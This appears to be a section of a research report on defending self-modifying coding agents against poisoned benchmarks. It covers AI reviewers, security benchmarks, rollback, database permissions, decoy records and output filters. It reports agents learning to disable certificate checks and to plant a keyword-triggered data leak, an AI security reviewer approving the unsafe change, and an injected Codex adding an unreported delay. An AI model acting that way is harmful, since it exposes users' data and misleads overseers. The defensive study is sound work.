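Automated tools can do part of the audit. Roesner and Kohno expect standard security scanners to detect code that always disables certificate checks, but they also expect attackers to respond with less obvious flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an AI agent that audits benchmarks for tasks that can be passed by cheating. It tries to get the highest score without solving any of the tasks. A poisoned certificate task has a different defect, because an agent can't pass it by doing careful work. An audit for poisoning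 would therefore need to attempt each task under a strict ban on insecure code.

Official advice on benchmarks also focuses on cheating. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests that evaluators review transcripts of agents' attempts, using AI tools to handle the volume, and close loopholes in the tasks. The same transcripts would show if an agent turned off a security check to pass. In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide, described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

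Roesner and Kohno's main benchmarks had five tasks each, so one person could audit each benchmark in a day. A few poisoned tasks would be much harder to find among hundreds of ordinary ones, but they leave open whether an attack diluted like this would still work.

### AI reviewers during self-modification

SICA already had three AI reviewers when it learned to disable certificate checks, and they approved the change. None of the three systems' instructions mentioned security, and Roesner and Kohno think this omission contributed to the failure. So they added a fourth reviewer, running on Qwen3.5-397B, and told it to veto any proposal that raised a security problem.

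In the first generation, the security reviewer noted that disabling the checks appeared to weaken security but approved the proposal. It reasoned that the change applied only to test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail there. Afterwards, the agent wrote insecure code for half of the held-out tasks.

In the next generation, the reviewer objected that the proposal traded security for benchmark results. It required the agent to try a verified connection first and "fall back to unverified" if that failed. All the held-out solutions were then safe.

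The required rule is still a poor one. An attacker posing as the library's payroll provider can't present a valid certificate, so the verified attempt fails, and a program that follows the rule then connects to the attacker without verification. The held-out tasks used servers with valid certificates, so the agent had no need to write the fallback.

This was one small experiment with one model. It shows that a security reviewer can help, and that the benchmark can influence both the reviewer and the agent.

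Roesner and Kohno suggest enforcing the reviewer's veto with ordinary program code, which would refuse to install a change without the reviewer's approval, whatever the benchmark score. This would have made the second decision binding but would not have helped with the first, because the reviewer approved the harmful change. Hiding the scores and failed tests from the reviewer might have helped there, since its approval relied on what the agent needed to pass, but nobody seems to have tried this.

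A fixed rule is harder to manipulate with persuasive language than an AI reviewer. Such a rule could reject any change that contains one of the few standard ways to disable certificate checks. A branch that exports data has no standard form, so catching the keyword backdoor would still require a reviewer who understands what the code is for.

The veto also has to be one the agent can't change, because SICA and Hyperagents can edit their own code. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends constraints that agents can't override and says agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

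Other software can tamper with an agent's instructions too. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library rewrote a project's instruction file. Codex then added an unwanted delay to a program and didn't mention it in its summary. NVIDIA recommends pinning each library to an exact version and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes. Such monitoring is less useful for an agent that is supposed to change its own instructions.

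### A trusted security benchmark

Roesner and Kohno also propose combining an untrusted benchmark with an internal one that rewards secure code. How the system combines the scores makes a large difference.

Suppose a team adds 20 security tasks of its own to five poisoned certificate tasks. An agent that always disables the check passes all five poisoned tasks and fails one security task. A safe agent fails the five and passes the rest:

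```
unsafe agent:  (5 + 19) / 25 = 96%
safe agent:    (0 + 20) / 25 = 80%
```

A system that selects the agent with the higher score would choose the unsafe one. To prevent this, the team would have to disqualify any agent that fails a security task, however well it does on other tasks.

The security tasks must also measure security properly. *RealSec-bench* (2026), a benchmark built from real Java projects, found that models often wrote code that passed its functional tests but contained critical vulnerabilities, and that they had particular trouble following data through several functions. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) warns that many security benchmarks run only one known attack against the repaired program. A superficial repair can stop that attack without fixing the cause, so these benchmarks overestimate how many repairs are correct.

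A keyword backdoor makes this problem worse. The one agent that learned to write the backdoor produced handlers that responded to "export", "list" and "all". A security test that sent "dump" would have passed those handlers. An internal benchmark for record handlers should therefore send requests and also analyse the code, for example with taint analysis.

### Human supervision

Roesner and Kohno support the idea of human supervision by citing an early version of a study that simulated a human supervisor. The current version, *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes the supervisor as a language model. It comments on the tasks, reasoning and results of models that train themselves on problems they create, and the system adds a summary of these comments to the models' instructions.

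The benefit varied between models. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a combined measure of how often harmful prompts succeeded fell from 11.2 per cent with a fixed safety prompt to 7.9 per cent with the supervisor. The model's resistance to gaming rewards rose from 43.9 to 73.2 per cent. For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, self-training raised the success of harmful prompts from 15.6 to 24.1 per cent, and the supervisor reduced it only to 22.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues didn't test poisoned benchmarks or measure insecure code, so their results provide little evidence on whether a person would stop this attack.

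The stronger argument for a human reviewer is that there is little to read. The original Darwin Gödel Machine run produced fewer than six agents a day, so a person could read each change to the scaffold. That is far less work than reviewing every program the agents later write. SICA and Hyperagents also recorded the certificate flaw as a plain-English instruction. A reviewer would still have to recognise the instruction as dangerous, but would not have to find two lines in a large program.

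The Australian Signals Directorate advises that a person should approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It would be sensible to require approval for changes to an agent's standing instructions too, because they affect everything the agent writes afterwards.

Removing people from the process altogether is risky even without an attacker. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that systems that modify their models, memories, tools or workflows can become less safe. The unsafe completion rate of SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. The survey treats it as an open question whether a system that excludes human input can stay safe through repeated changes.

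### Trying to clean a contaminated agent

Roesner and Kohno took one agent from each system that had learned to disable certificate checks and let it continue to evolve on four different benchmarks. The DGM, again with the altered diagnosis prompt, ran for about ten more generations, Hyperagents for five and SICA for four.

The first benchmark was the original poisoned one, for comparison, and the second was its clean version. The third was CWEval, a published benchmark that tests both function and security, with an added certificate task. The fourth was written to undo the contamination, with tasks that resembled the poisoned ones but penalised the flaw. The table shows how many of 30 held-out solutions then disabled the check.

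| System and model | Poisoned | Clean | CWEval with a certificate task | Written to remove this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, Qwen3.5-397B | 29 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean benchmark failed because code without the certificate check works with an honest server. All three agents got full marks on it, so selection had no basis for changing them.

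CWEval failed because its added task left out the cue. The task asked for a function that fetches data from an address, but it mentioned neither HTTPS nor security, and the program received the address only when it ran. Without the cue, the agents disabled the check only about half the time, so they could often pass. The held-out tasks contained HTTPS addresses, which triggered the behaviour again. SICA's agent scored 100 per cent on CWEval and still disabled the check in every held-out solution, so a good result on a general security benchmark doesn't prove that an agent is clean.

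The specially written benchmark used the same cues as the poisoned one and penalised the flaw, but only Hyperagents removed the harmful part completely, by deleting its instruction. SICA rewrote its instruction to allow disabling the check only when a task explicitly involves a self-signed certificate. The DGM built a second, safe tool but kept the old one and used it in eight of the 30 solutions. An agent can improve its score by adding a safe option without removing the dangerous one.

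Each result comes from one agent and one continued run, and longer runs might have removed more. Nobody has repeated the test with the keyword backdoor. A team that tried would also need to know the keywords. If it knew about and penalised only "export", an agent could keep "list" and "all" as triggers.

Giving a task a name that suggests security doesn't reliably make agents behave safely. Agents that had learned to skip the JWT signature check behaved safely in tasks called "authenticate_user" and "verify_request", but with certificates, the results depended on the agent and model.

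Waiting for agents to become safe again is no more promising. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents that stored and reused their experiences became more vulnerable to attacks early on and stayed that way, with no model returning to its original level of safety. In a related attack, Wu and colleagues found that agents kept malicious code they had copied into their own tools even after the researchers removed the original. Quarantining the tools that agents wrote contained the problem better than a warning in the prompt, but it also limited how much the agents could improve.

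### Going back to an earlier version

Operators don't need to identify the poison if they can restore a version from before the contamination. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping versions of agents so that operators can return to known good behaviour. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for mechanisms that restore the last known safe state.

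Self-modifying systems are well suited to rollback because they usually keep their earlier agents. The team also needs a record of which benchmark each generation used, or it can't tell which version is safe. In one of SICA's poisoned runs, the harmful instruction was present in the first new generation, so only the seed agent was clean. Rolling back also discards every useful improvement made after the restored version.

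Restoring the scaffold doesn't repair poisoned model weights or change programs the agent has already written. Roesner and Kohno note that if people had used the contaminated systems for production code, they would have had to consider notifying everyone who ran that code. A team should therefore record which version of an agent wrote each program, so it knows which programs to inspect.

### Keeping secrets away from the program

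The library's backdoor can leak salaries and addresses only because the directory program can read them. The simplest protection is to move those fields to a separate payroll store that the directory program can't access. The trigger keyword "Bluebird" then returns a list of titles and extensions that the public can already look up one at a time.

If both kinds of data have to stay in one database, the database can enforce the separation:

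```
CREATE VIEW directory AS
    SELECT name, title, phone FROM staff;

REVOKE ALL ON staff FROM directory_program;
GRANT SELECT ON directory TO directory_program;
```

A view is a stored query that programs can read like a table. The first command creates a view containing only the public fields. The other two remove the directory program's access to the full table and let it read the view instead. If an agent later adds code to read salaries, the database will block it, whatever keyword the visitor typed.

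The clinic can't solve its problem this way, because its record handler needs complete medical records. It needs a rule that restricts rows instead of columns, such as one that lets patients read only the records with their own patient number. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can apply such a rule to every query. The export branch would still query all the records, but a patient who used it would get only their own.

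This works only if the database can reliably identify who is making the request. If the record handler supplies the patient's number, a malicious handler could send a different one. A separate login service that the handler can't imitate is safer.

The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to give each agent the minimum access its task requires and never to grant broad access to sensitive data. This advice covers the access agents have while they work, but the same principle applies to the programs they produce. The coding agent should not set its program's database permissions, since it could grant too much access.

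These limits don't protect data that a program legitimately needs. A backdoor in the payroll page could still return every salary, because the payroll clerk uses that page to see them.

### Decoy records

A decoy is an invented record that no legitimate reply should contain. The library could add a record for an employee called Nora Quill, with the address "62 Lantern Row", to the same store as the real staff records. A separate monitor would search each reply to the public for that address. When somebody typed "bluebird", the reply would include Nora's full record and the monitor would raise an alarm, even though nobody at the library knew the keyword.

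A fake employee record planted in the payroll database can help expose a backdoor if a monitor searches the software's replies for it. The monitor should search for the fake employee's address, not her name, because a visitor might type the name and get an ordinary reply that repeats it. The payroll program has to skip her when it pays salaries, and the monitor has to ignore the payroll clerk's page, where her record normally appears. If the monitor only logs matches, the data will have leaked before anyone reads the alarm. Holding each reply until the search finishes can stop the leak, but it adds a short delay.

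Decoys work best against large leaks. If a fraction d of the records are decoys and a leak contains k records chosen at random from a large store, the chance of catching it is approximately:

```
1 - (1 - d)^k
```

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records, of which 100 are decoys. A leak of 300 records has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one decoy, but a leak of ten has only about a 10 per cent chance. An attacker who asks for one particular patient will almost certainly avoid the decoys.

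Developers can also use decoys in testing, by putting records like the one that Roesner and Kohno marked "SECRET" in a test copy of the program and having a fuzzer report any reply that contains one. The fuzzer has to find the keyword itself, whereas in the live program the attacker supplies it.

The Australian guidance recommends data loss prevention, which includes searching outgoing data for sensitive material, but it doesn't discuss decoys.

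### Why blocking outbound connections is not enough

The Australian Signals Directorate lists outgoing network traffic among the actions that may need human approval. Blocking new outgoing connections would not stop the directory's backdoor, because it sends its data over the connection the visitor opened. A firewall could not block that response without also blocking responses to every other visitor.

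The library can instead restrict what an answer may contain. A small component between the program and the visitor could allow only one job title and one extension, or the message "No such person", and replace anything else with an error. It would block the reply to "bluebird" because that reply contains two people's names, salaries and addresses. Someone other than the agent that wrote the directory should write this component, or the same mistake could appear in both. This approach suits services with short, predictable replies. A program that produces long reports needs looser rules, which leave more room for private data.
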